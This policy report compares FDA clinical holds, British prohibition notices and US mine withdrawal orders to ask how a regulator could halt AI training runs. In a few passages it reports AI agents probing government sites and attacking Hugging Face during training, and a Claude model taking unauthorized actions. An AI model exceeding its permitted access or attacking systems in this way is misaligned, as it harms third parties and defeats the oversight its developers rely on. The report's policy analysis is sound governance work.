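# What regulatory stop orders in drugs and workplace safety teach about halting AI training

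## What a stop order is, and the stages of building an AI model

A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop a specified activity immediately and not resume it until the recipient meets a condition. Regulators have issued such orders for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halts drug trials, British safety inspectors halt work with dangerous machines, and US mine inspectors order people out of hazardous parts of a mine, often before any hearing. Artificial intelligence has only recently faced similar action. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led the developer Anthropic to take two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Both models were already finished. This report asks what a government that wanted to act earlier, by halting a training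 run (the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model), could learn from the authorities that already halt drug trials and dangerous work.

### Four features of a stop order

The recipient of a stop order must comply whether or not it agrees. For example, the FDA can issue a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a trial. The company behind the trial may not proceed until the agency tells it the hold is over, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*.

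It also takes effect at once. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a slower instrument, the improvement notice, which requires an employer to fix a breach of the law. According to the table of powers in HSE's *Notices*, an improvement notice takes effect at least 21 days after issue, while an immediate prohibition notice takes effect immediately.

A stop order applies to one party or one activity. HSE's *Types of notice* gives the examples of using a defective scaffold and using an unguarded power press. An order against one employer's scaffold takes that scaffold out of use but does not stop the rest of the building trade.

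Finally, a stop order can be lifted once a condition is met. Parliament wrote this feature into section 46 of the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008*, which lets ministers give regulators a power to serve "stop notices". A stop notice prohibits a person from carrying on an activity until that person has taken the steps it lists, which must remove or reduce the harm. A regulator therefore cannot keep a plant shut to win an unrelated concession. According to the Act's official notes, a notice might halt a manufacturing process, a piece of equipment or the sale of a product. The power also covers an activity that someone is likely to carry on but has not yet started, just as a clinical hold can block a trial before the first dose. This matters for AI because some training runs exist only as plans.

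Several other measures resemble stop orders. One is refusal of a licence, which keeps an activity from becoming lawful in the first place and requires the applicant to make the case for it. For instance, the FDA can refuse to file an incomplete application to market a vaccine, in which case the maker still cannot start selling it. FDA's *Clinical Hold / Refusal to File Meetings* treats these refusals separately from holds. Under a stop power, the activity is lawful by default and the authority has to act to halt it. This distinction may be blurring in AI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a new "de facto" licensing system for AI models in the United States, based on a framework that the administration had not published.

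A product recall applies to goods already sold, such as cars with faulty airbags. A fine penalizes a breach without stopping the activity. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models that break the EU's AI Act, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A court injunction can have all four features, but a judge issues it, whereas a regulator with stop powers issues a stop order itself. For example, a regulator that wants an injunction forbidding a landfill operator to take more waste must argue for it in court. *Enforcement Powers* (2014), guidance from the Welsh environmental regulator, Natural Resources Wales, lists injunctions and stop notices as separate tools.

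A general moratorium binds everyone in a field. It might, for example, bar all companies from training a model above a given size. *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (Krueger, 2026) argues that the June order shows such a moratorium is possible. The order does show that a government will act against a leading developer, but binding one named company is a far smaller task than binding every developer in every country. Some who want slower development also reject a general moratorium outright. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legal speed limits but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

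Voluntary pauses come closest to a stop order, and AI developers have made several. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training of its latest models and said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The pause was immediate, specific and conditional, but it was not binding, because OpenAI set the condition, judges whether it has been met, and can revise either the condition or its judgment.

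### Weights and checkpoints

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. According to Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?*, each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the model's simple processing units, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In a report on how to secure weights, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, describe them as the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities. Security is a concern because weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run the model.

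The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main parts of training. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones.

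At intervals during this process, developers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state. That state includes the "optimizer" values, which the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints more efficient, describes how engineers can reload the latest checkpoint after a failure and continue with little lost. Weights saved without the optimizer values are enough to use the model as it stands, but not to resume a run in this way.

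Engineers often reload models from checkpoints during training. Meta's Llama 3 405B trained for 54 days on about 16,000 chips and hit a failure every 2.8 hours, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which works out to about 460 failures. Saving a checkpoint can take less than ten seconds, as Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TierCheck* in tests on models with up to 40 billion weights. A halt therefore need not destroy the work done so far, and it leaves a partly trained model on disk, ready to resume.

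### The points at which an order could fall

Before a run starts, the developer collects and cleans data and reserves chips, which takes long enough for an authority to learn of the run. Training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to EU guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ calculations in training, or of expecting to. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so notice can arrive before the model legally exists. Developers have also delayed runs voluntarily at this stage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI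 guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027.

Once a run is under way, a halt can apply to just part of it, so an order that said only "stop training" would leave room for dispute about what had to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which had not begun, stayed on hold for longer. Work on customer-facing products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's pauses that summer were narrower and covered only some training environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

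The OpenAI pause also shows why anyone would want to stop a training run rather than wait for the product. It followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup, by OpenAI's own agents, which are models that act on computers with little supervision. OpenAI had ranked its leading reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A model with those capabilities and that access can do harm while it is still in training.

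The gap between the end of training and the developer's first use of the model can be very short. Lotz reported that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is experimental and voluntary, and it applies only to that use.

Internal use, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, is the stage that outsiders see least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that, unlike customers, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that an internal model may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or outside tests that follow a public release, so a regulator may not know that there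 is anything to stop. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing, long before a drug is sold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, found that governance of internal use "appears absent".

Most proposals for a stop power target deployment, which here means making a model available to people outside the developer. Anthropic argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that release makes a good main checkpoint. She told Axios that companies are in a hurry to launch, so there will be pressure to rush any test or approval required before release.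 Toner would assess each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, whether or not a release is near.

After deployment, the effect of a stop order depends largely on how the developer released the model. If customers reach it through the developer's own computers, the developer can switch off their access. But if the developer published the weights for anyone to download, no order to the developer can get them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released".

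| When the order falls | What it halts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | The start of the computation | Data, code, chips and earlier models |
| During a run | Further changes to the weights | The latest checkpoint, with a partly trained model in it |
| After training, before internal use | The developer's first work with the model | The complete weights |
| During internal use | The developer's further work with the model | The complete weights, plus any code or research the model has already produced |
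| At deployment | Access for outsiders | The complete weights, and internal use |
| After deployment | Access through the developer's computers | The complete weights and internal use, plus any copies that outsiders have downloaded |

An order against deployment leaves the trained model with its developer, who can still use it to write software or design its successor. The model can also still be stolen. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of release because what a company does privately with its best model shapes what it sells later. A drug compound that a company may not give to patients has no comparable use.

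That would seem to favour stopping early, but an authority has little evidence at that point. Before a run begins there is no model to test, so the authority would have to argue from the size of the planned run, the behaviour of earlier models or weaknesses in the developer's security. By deployment it can examine a finished model, but much of what it might have wanted to prevent may already have happened inside the company.

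### Five questions for any stop power

How a stop power works, in any industry and at any stage of building a model, depends on five things: what triggers it, who decides to use it, what hearing follows, who must obey it, and what ends it.

The grounds for a stop order vary even within one country. To serve a stop notice under the 2008 Act, a British regulator must reasonably believe both that an activity is causing or risks serious harm and that it involves, or is likely to involve, an offence. To serve a prohibition notice under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector needs only to believe that the activity could seriously injure someone. The decision may belong to a single inspector, a senior official or a minister, who have different expertise and answer to different people. After the June order, Axios concluded that the United States had the power and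 the willingness to stop a leading AI model but no clear answer on who should make that decision or what evidence should prompt it.

The hearing matters because a stop order usually takes effect before the recipient can argue against it. How soon the hearing takes place, and whether work stays halted until then, can determine how much harm a mistaken order does. Obedience depends partly on what an inspector can see, and a scaffold is easier to inspect than a computation. An order is effectively a ban if it sets no condition for lifting it that the recipient could ever meet, but one that lapses when the recipient declares itself satisfied gives little more protection than a voluntary pause.

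## Clinical holds: how the FDA stops a drug trial

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a trial's sponsor must send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The sponsor is whoever submits the application, which may be a drug company, a university or a single doctor. The application describes the planned trial, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of animal tests. The FDA does not have to approve the trial before it starts. Under section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2020), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

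The FDA can object to a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold. It can do this "at any time", even when the trial has been running for years. The agency must state the basis for the hold, including the specific information it relied on, and confirm the hold in writing. It does not have to conduct a hearing first.

### The grounds for a hold

The Act itself names only one ground for a hold, that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial. To judge whether a risk is unreasonable, the FDA must consider the disease, the volunteers' health, the design of the trial and the qualifications of the doctors running it, as well as the drug. A side effect that would rule out a new hay fever remedy may be tolerable in a drug for people dying of leukaemia.

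The Act also lets the FDA add grounds by regulation, and it has added a good many. They are in section 312.42 of its rules, which anyone can read in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For a phase 1 trial, the first and usually smallest test in people, the FDA may impose a hold if it finds any of the following:

- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
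- The doctors running the trial lack the training and experience for it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells those doctors about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring. (Some exceptions apply.)

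Phase 2 and 3 trials are larger and test whether the drug works. The FDA can stop them on any of the phase 1 grounds, or because the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Such a trial would put people at risk without producing useful evidence. The FDA has further grounds for stopping studies that lack adequate controls. For instance, it can stop one because it is drawing patients away from a better-designed study, or because another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

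The FDA can stop a trial without evidence that the drug is dangerous if the sponsor has not supplied the information the agency needs to judge the danger. This puts the burden of proof on the sponsor. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre, which handles most medicines, put 125 new applications on hold. In 67 of those cases it objected to the clinical plan, and in 62 of the 67 the objection was not based on harm seen in people. Usually the plan lacked safeguards, such as rules for when to stop dosing a patient who reacted badly. Other applications were incomplete. Seven lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section, and two left out what was in the placebo.

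Before a new compound's first human trial, the FDA has as little evidence to work from as an authority would have before an AI training run begins. It requires the sponsor to provide the evidence and treats a gap as a reason to wait. This works partly because both sides know what a full application contains. FDA regulations list the required information, and international guidance sets out which animal studies a sponsor should run. Without such a list, officials could decide for themselves what counts as "insufficient information."

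### How the FDA imposes a hold

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to discuss the problem with the sponsor and resolve it before ordering a hold. *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the FDA drug centre's internal procedure, requires a team leader or more senior manager to take part in that discussion. Specialist reviewers then recommend for or against a hold. The director of the division that reviews the drug makes the decision, and may consult a superior but may not delegate the decision to a subordinate.

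The director can impose the hold by telephone. The sponsor gets a brief explanation at the time and a full written one within 30 days. The written explanation must give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor has to take. If reviewers have other criticisms that would not justify a hold, the FDA must label them as such or send them separately, so the sponsor knows which problems it must fix before the trial can go ahead.

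Some in the industry doubt that the FDA talks to sponsors early enough. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that the agency's questions tend to start on day 29. After several rounds of questions, he said, "some trials never go off clinical hold". The same year, two senior members of a House health subcommittee wrote to Peter Marks, head of the FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. They were concerned that the centre was imposing holds over issues that discussion might have settled. Marks pointed to the growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors, applications missing key information, and the centre's own workload.

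Both explanations are plausible, and the 30-day rule makes the first more so. A reviewer who still has doubts on day 29 must either let the trial start or recommend a hold, so reviewers probably recommend some holds to get more time to read. The short deadline protects sponsors from an agency that never answers, but it can also lead to holds that a longer review would have avoided.

### Full and partial holds

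A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one trial, one dose or one age group. When the FDA puts a running trial on hold, the sponsor may not enrol anyone new and must take current patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

This exception matters because stopping a treatment can do harm. In October 2023 a patient died in a trial of lacutamab, a lymphoma drug made by Innate Pharma. The FDA stopped all enrolment but let patients who were benefiting stay on the drug if they consented again, according to Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024). The hold ended in January 2024, and Innate said that it and the FDA had concluded that the drug did not cause the death. The FDA had good reason to stop enrolment given what it knew in October, but the trial lost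 about three months of recruitment over a death that was then judged unrelated to the drug.

Even a partial hold can limit what a trial can find out. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes a trial of a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA imposed a partial hold because an animal study had found damage to clusters of nerve cells near the spine, although the animals had no obvious symptoms. By then, the researchers had given the highest dose to only 4 of the 24 patients planned. They searched the patients' records for signs of the same damage and found none. The FDA lifted the hold on July 30, 2021, after seeing longer-term animal results, but the last patient visit had been in May, so the high-dose group never filled.

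In December 2019 the FDA imposed another partial hold, barring patients under 14 from taking palovarotene, an experimental drug for bone disorders, because of concern that it made children's bones stop growing too early. The concern arose in trials for one disease, but *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis* reports that the hold also stopped all recruitment and dosing in a trial for a different disease. That trial closed less than four months later.

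### How a hold ends

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor sends what the FDA calls a complete response. A response is complete if it addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, whether or not it resolves them all. The drug centre's staff have 14 days to tell the sponsor that something is missing. If the response is complete, the FDA must reply in writing within 30 days of receiving it. The FDA can lift the hold, reduce a full hold to a partial one, or keep the hold in place, and it must give its reasons. It may also keep the hold because of new problems it finds in the response.

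If the FDA misses the deadline, the hold stays in force. A sponsor may therefore start a first trial if the agency doesn't reply, but once a hold is in place, it needs the agency's permission to proceed. Under the drug centre's procedure, which treats late replies as rare, staff are supposed to call the sponsor and explain the delay. The rule puts some pressure on officials without making patients bear the risk of a slow reply, although the delay is a burden on the sponsor. Anyone drafting a power to stop AI training would have to decide whether a developer may proceed when the regulator doesn't reply, both before training starts and after a stop order.

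A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, but few go to court. The drug companies Regenxbio and Vanda both have. Regenxbio sued in November 2019, arguing that the agency had held up its eye treatment without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later.

If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the application inactive after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. The sponsor must then have any remaining stocks of the drug returned or disposed of. To restart, it must submit a new plan and wait 30 days.

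If the FDA terminates an application, the sponsor must end all trials under it and recall or dispose of the unused drug. Some grounds for termination are the same as for a hold. Others include false statements, failure to report serious side effects, unjustified commercial promotion of the drug, and five years of inactive status. Termination requires much more procedure than a hold. The FDA must send a written proposal, allow 30 days for a reply and, if it rejects the reply, offer a hearing. It can terminate first and offer the hearing afterwards only when a trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger", and the head of an FDA centre must make that decision. (A separate power lets the government suspend approval of a marketed drug that is an "imminent hazard".) The FDA generally tries informal talks or a hold before it proposes termination.

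### How often the FDA imposes holds, and for how long

Neither the FDA nor sponsors have to make holds public. Listed companies usually disclose them to shareholders, but a university or a private company may never do so. In 2017, former FDA deputy commissioner Joshua Sharfstein and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose every hold and publish a summary of its reasons within 10 days. Much of the process is still private, so the evidence comes from the FDA's own records and researchers' tallies of company announcements.

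The FDA's most detailed records are from fiscal 2013, when its drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Applications from companies and academic researchers were held at about the same rate. Some holds had more than one reason; 67 involved problems in the clinical plan, 60 in the quality of the product, and 39 in the animal studies. The most common quality problem was a missing certificate of analysis, the laboratory document that shows what a batch of the drug contains.

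Within a year, 64 of the 125 came off hold, after a median of 111 days. That median makes holds look shorter than they were because it leaves out the 61 that were still on hold or that sponsors had withdrawn. If all 125 are ranked by how long they waited, the median is the second-slowest of the 64 that came off hold. The figures also cover only one year and one centre, and leave out holds on trials already under way, which are the closest equivalent to halting a training run in progress.

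The rate was similar for cancer drugs. A 2020 FDA analysis, summarized by Awesome Capital, found that the agency had put on hold 75 of the 956 products in applications from 2014 to 2017, or about 8%. Two thirds of those holds came before phase 1 began, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, or the rules on who could take part. The FDA most often stopped drugs that no person had yet taken, or sponsors with little experience of trials.

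Tallies of company announcements show a different pattern. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) reports 39 holds on cancer drugs, found in press releases and investor calls from 2016 to 2021. Toxicity was the reason for 29 and manufacturing for 7. All 7 manufacturing holds were resolved, in a median of 108 days. Of the toxicity holds, 18 were resolved, in a median of 74 days, 6 ended in termination, and 5 were still in force.

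A 2023 study of cell and gene therapies, also based on public announcements, found 33 holds between January 2020 and December 2022. The FDA had lifted about 80% of them by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months, although some lasted more than 19 months. Most holds followed a death or another medical problem in a trial, and about a quarter concerned chemistry or manufacturing. For at least half of the lifted holds, the FDA had required a change to the trial's protocol (its written plan).

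Deaths and side effects probably account for a larger share of holds in these tallies than in the FDA's files, because companies announce the holds that investors will care about. The tallies also miss most holds. According to Pink Sheet, the biologics centre imposed 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2022 alone, more than twice as many as the 2023 study found in three years. The durations in both tallies therefore describe publicized holds, and unpublicized ones may be shorter or longer.

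Reports that holds are becoming more common need similar care. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained FDA data showing 747 holds in 2022, up from an average of 664 a year between 2017 and 2021. Holds rose by 66% from 2014 to 2021, but trial applications rose by 43%, so holds per application rose by only about 16%. The trend also differs between the FDA's centres. The drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), its highest total in 12 years. At the biologics centre, holds on cell and gene therapies had fallen by about half since 2018, which an official there credited partly to earlier contact with sponsors, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). The two centres' totals for 2022 add up to only 495, against the *Journal*'s 747, which suggests that the counts use different definitions.

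A hold can cost a small company a lot even when it ends well. Snyder and colleagues found that share prices of small and medium-sized biotechnology companies fell by a median of 15% when the companies announced a toxicity hold, while large drug companies' share prices did not move. The study did not adjust for wider stock market movements. It also could not include companies that had since disappeared, so the worst cases are probably missing.

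Lifting a hold too soon can lead to more deaths. In 2016 Juno, a biotechnology company, was testing JCAR015, a cancer treatment made from engineered immune cells. Three of the first 20 patients died, and the FDA imposed a hold on July 7. The suspected cause was fludarabine, a drug given to patients beforehand to prepare their bodies for the cells, and the FDA lifted the hold on July 12. Two more patients then died. A second hold in November lasted indefinitely, and Juno moved to a redesigned version that the FDA later approved. The company lost about $1.4 billion in market value at each announcement. The July hold was fast and specific, but the FDA lifted it based on an explanation that proved inadequate.

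The FDA still imposes holds over very few cases. In January 2026 it put two of Regenxbio's gene therapies, RGX-121 and RGX-111, on hold after a preliminary analysis of a brain tumour in one participant, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*. The agency was by then close to its deadline for deciding whether to approve RGX-121.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. A strict diet and medication controlled it. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, where researchers used a modified cold virus to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into the liver. He was in the highest-dose group and died four days after the infusion.

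After Gelsinger's death, FDA inspectors found that the researchers had continued the trial even though some earlier volunteers had shown liver reactions serious enough that the trial's own protocol required stopping and consulting the FDA. They also found that the consent form Gelsinger signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related virus.

The agency had the power to stop the trial throughout, but it lacked the information it needed because it relied on the researchers to send it. Sponsors must promptly investigate safety problems and report serious ones, but a sponsor that believes its treatment works has reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. The power to stop a trial "at any time" is of little use if only the people running it know when it should be stopped. The same would be true of a power to halt AI training if the regulator learned about a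 model's behaviour only from the company training it.

In January 2000 the FDA halted all the institute's gene therapy trials in people, including trials for other diseases in which nobody had died. The inspectors had found failures in how the institute ran its research that could have affected any of its trials. An order confined to Gelsinger's trial would have dealt with only one virus and one dose. *20 Years of Legislation*, a history of gene technology regulation, records that a major investigation and tighter oversight followed. The FDA later described this use of the power in a draft guidance, *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002). It covers holds on a study or a study site where an investigator has seriously broken the rules on clinical trials or submitted false information.

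In January 2003, three years after the Pennsylvania halt, the FDA halted every US trial that used retroviruses to carry genes into blood stem cells. It had just learned that a second child in a French trial had developed a leukaemia-like illness after this kind of gene therapy for severe combined immunodeficiency, or "bubble baby syndrome". According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, the treatment had worked against the original disease in both children. The American sponsors had done nothing wrong, and the FDA did not oversee the French trial. The halt was closer to a moratorium than to an ordinary hold, but it was short. An advisory committee met at the end of February to discuss safeguards that would let trials for life-threatening diseases go ahead, and the FDA eased the halt in April.

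## Prohibition notices and mine withdrawal orders: how inspectors stop work

The FDA usually decides on a clinical hold from documents the sponsor has submitted. Safety inspectors go to the workplace and can stop work the same day based on what they see. How much an inspector can do alone depends on the country and the industry. In Britain, an inspector can halt almost any dangerous work by serving a notice. In the United States, a mine inspector can order everyone out of part of a mine, but an inspector on a building site usually has to ask the employer to stop and, if the employer refuses, ask government lawyers to go to court.

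### Britain: one inspector's opinion

Under section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector who thinks an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls it. No senior official or judge has to agree first. The notice must state the inspector's opinion, specify the causes of the risk, and direct that the activity stop until someone has fixed them.

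An inspector can issue a prohibition notice because of a risk alone, even if the employer has not broken any law. A builder who has followed every regulation could still receive one because a crack has opened in a neighbour's wall above the site. If the inspector thinks there is a breach, the notice must identify the rule and give reasons.

HSE is the main enforcer, but the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes the Office for Nuclear Regulation responsible for nuclear sites and lets ministers assign enforcement at other workplaces to local authorities. This division puts nuclear specialists in charge of nuclear sites, and an inspector's opinion carries more weight when the inspector knows the industry.

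Parliament has broadened the power since 1974. The original Act let an inspector stop work at once only if the risk was imminent, and it covered future work only if someone was "about to" carry it out. In 1987 Parliament dropped the requirement of imminent risk and changed "about to" to "likely". An inspector can now immediately stop work that may not hurt anyone for months, or forbid work that has not begun.

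The inspector can also set a later date for the stop. This is useful when stopping abruptly would itself be dangerous, as it might be in a chemical plant that takes a day to shut down safely.

The Act defines injury to include disease. In July 2026 HSE served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, a company that employers pay to check workers for early signs of work-related illness. Its staff were unqualified and unsupervised, according to the law firm Gordons' *The HSE issues first ever Prohibition Notice* (2026). They might have harmed workers indirectly, by missing the first signs of a serious disease and so leaving them in the jobs that were making them ill. HSE treated that as a risk of serious personal injury and stopped the checks. An imminence test would probably have ruled out the notice, since such diseases can take years to develop.

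Under section 22, the ban lasts until someone has remedied the matters in the notice, and the employer may decide when that has happened without an inspector returning to approve the restart. If the employer restarts work and is wrong, it has broken the notice, which is a crime. This saves time for an employer that has fixed an obvious fault, compared with a clinical hold, which only the FDA can lift. This approach works best where a court could later tell whether the fault was fixed.

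In many factories, a court could tell whether a hazard had been fixed. A planer at a Norfolk company that makes animal bedding had access doors that workers could open while the blades were turning, and in May 2024 a worker clearing a blockage partially severed two fingers. The company then fitted switches that stop the machine whenever a door opens, according to HSE's *Fine for animal bedding manufacturer after worker loses fingers in machinery*. An inspector who had seen the machine before the accident would have known what to ask for, and anyone could have checked that the switches worked by opening a door.

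To serve the slower improvement notice, an inspector must believe that an employer is breaking safety law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again. Work can continue while the employer fixes the problem. After an explosion killed four men at a sewage works in Avonmouth in December 2020, HSE served an improvement notice on the operator, Wessex Water, on January 22, 2021. The company had until March 12 to show that it had properly assessed the risk of fire and explosion at the site. It later pleaded guilty to failing to comply with the notice.

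Seven weeks may be reasonable for a written risk assessment, but it would be far too long to leave a worker next to an unguarded blade. An inspector can serve both kinds of notice on the same employer, as HSE did with the occupational health provider.

Either notice deals with the problem the inspector has found, and other problems may remain. HSE took enforcement action over machine guards at a napkin factory in St Helens in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021. A worker there later lost two fingers and parts of two others in a machine that had no interlocked guard over its rollers. The company's record might have justified checking every machine in the factory, but section 22, unlike American mine law, does not make repeated failures a separate ground for stopping work.

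### How often HSE uses its notices

HSE issued more than 4,400 notices in 2024/25, about 3,200 of them improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices. It issued more than three prohibition notices a day, roughly three times the rate at which the FDA's drug centre imposed holds in 2022.

The previous year's totals were much higher, at about 5,200 improvement notices and 1,800 prohibition notices according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, so prohibition notices fell by a third in one year. British workplaces probably did not become a third safer in that time, since HSE described the rate of work-related illness as broadly flat over the past four years. Changes in how many sites inspectors visited, or in what they chose to do there, are a more plausible explanation. The number of stop orders therefore reflects a regulator's activity at least as much as the level of danger.

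The total has since risen again, to more than 4,800 notices, according to Bridges in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, a November 2026 article on HSE's latest annual report. HSE completed 265 prosecutions in the same period, about one for every 18 notices. It issues notices routinely, and most never lead to a trial.

Unlike clinical holds, prohibition notices are public. *Served with a prohibition notice*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Gateley, warns that the notices appear on a public register. A customer or journalist can look up which firms have received one.

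### US mines: everyone out

American mine inspectors got their powers slowly, and usually after disasters. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* recounts how a 1907 explosion that killed 362 coal miners at Monongah, West Virginia, led Congress to create a Bureau of Mines in 1910. The bureau could study mine safety, but its staff gained the right to enter mines only in 1941 and the power to order miners out only in 1952, after an explosion at an Illinois mine killed 119. Congress strengthened the law in 1969 and again in 1977, when it passed the current Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, usually called the Mine Act.

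The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the Act. Its inspectors, who need no warrant, must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice.

The Act's strongest power is the imminent danger order, in section 107(a). An imminent danger is a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. Examples might include methane building up near electrical equipment, or a loose slab of roof above a walkway. An inspector who finds such a danger must decide how much of the mine is affected and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area. As in Britain, this applies even if nobody has broken a rule.

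A withdrawal order exempts people needed to fix the problem, certain officials, and qualified representatives of the miners. Everyone else must stay out until an inspector determines that the danger and the conditions that caused it no longer exist. The operator cannot make that decision, even when the repair is obvious.

Other withdrawal orders depend on how the operator has behaved. When an inspector finds an ordinary violation, they issue a citation with a deadline for correcting it. If the inspector returns after the deadline, finds the violation still there and sees no good reason to allow more time, section 104(b) requires them to order people out of the affected area. The violation might be a missing guard that would not have justified a stop on the first visit.

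Section 104(d) applies to a mine operator's "unwarrantable failure" to comply with the rules, which the tribunal that hears mine cases has interpreted as conduct worse than ordinary negligence. A foreman who knows that coal dust is piling up and keeps the conveyor running might be an example. The first such failure brings a citation if it could contribute significantly to a hazard, and a second within 90 days brings a withdrawal order. After that, each similar violation brings another order until an inspection of the mine finds no such violations.

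Under section 104(e), MSHA can also notify an operator that its mine has a pattern of serious violations. If an inspector finds another serious violation within 90 days, MSHA must clear the affected area, and it must do so again for each later serious violation. Pattern status ends only when inspectors check the whole mine and find no serious violations. Congress added this power in 1977, but MSHA did not put a mine on pattern status until 2011.

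These two provisions would have been useful at the napkin factory in St Helens because they make an operator's record part of the case for stopping work. A British inspector applies the same test to the tenth unguarded machine as to the first, whereas an American mine inspector needs less evidence of immediate danger each time, because the operator has already shown that it does not reliably fix problems when given the chance. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator stop a developer's work more readily if the developer had repeatedly broken its own safety commitments.

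After an accident, section 103(k) lets an inspector who is present issue whatever orders seem necessary to keep people safe. The operator then needs the inspector's approval for its plan to rescue people, recover the mine or return it to normal. Inspectors can close the area around an explosion before they know the cause, and the operator cannot reopen it based only on its own theory of what happened. In Juno's cancer trial, the company blamed patient deaths on one chemotherapy drug and resumed the trial without it, but more patients died.

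Section 107(b) covers the less common case in which a mine's conditions are not yet an imminent danger, but no existing technology can correct them and nobody can give reasonable assurance that they will not become one. The inspector can then issue a notice, but cannot clear the area on that basis alone. The Secretary of Labor has to investigate and allow a public hearing before ordering people out. Of the situations the Act covers, this is the closest to that of an AI developer whose model has dangerous tendencies that nobody yet knows how to remove.

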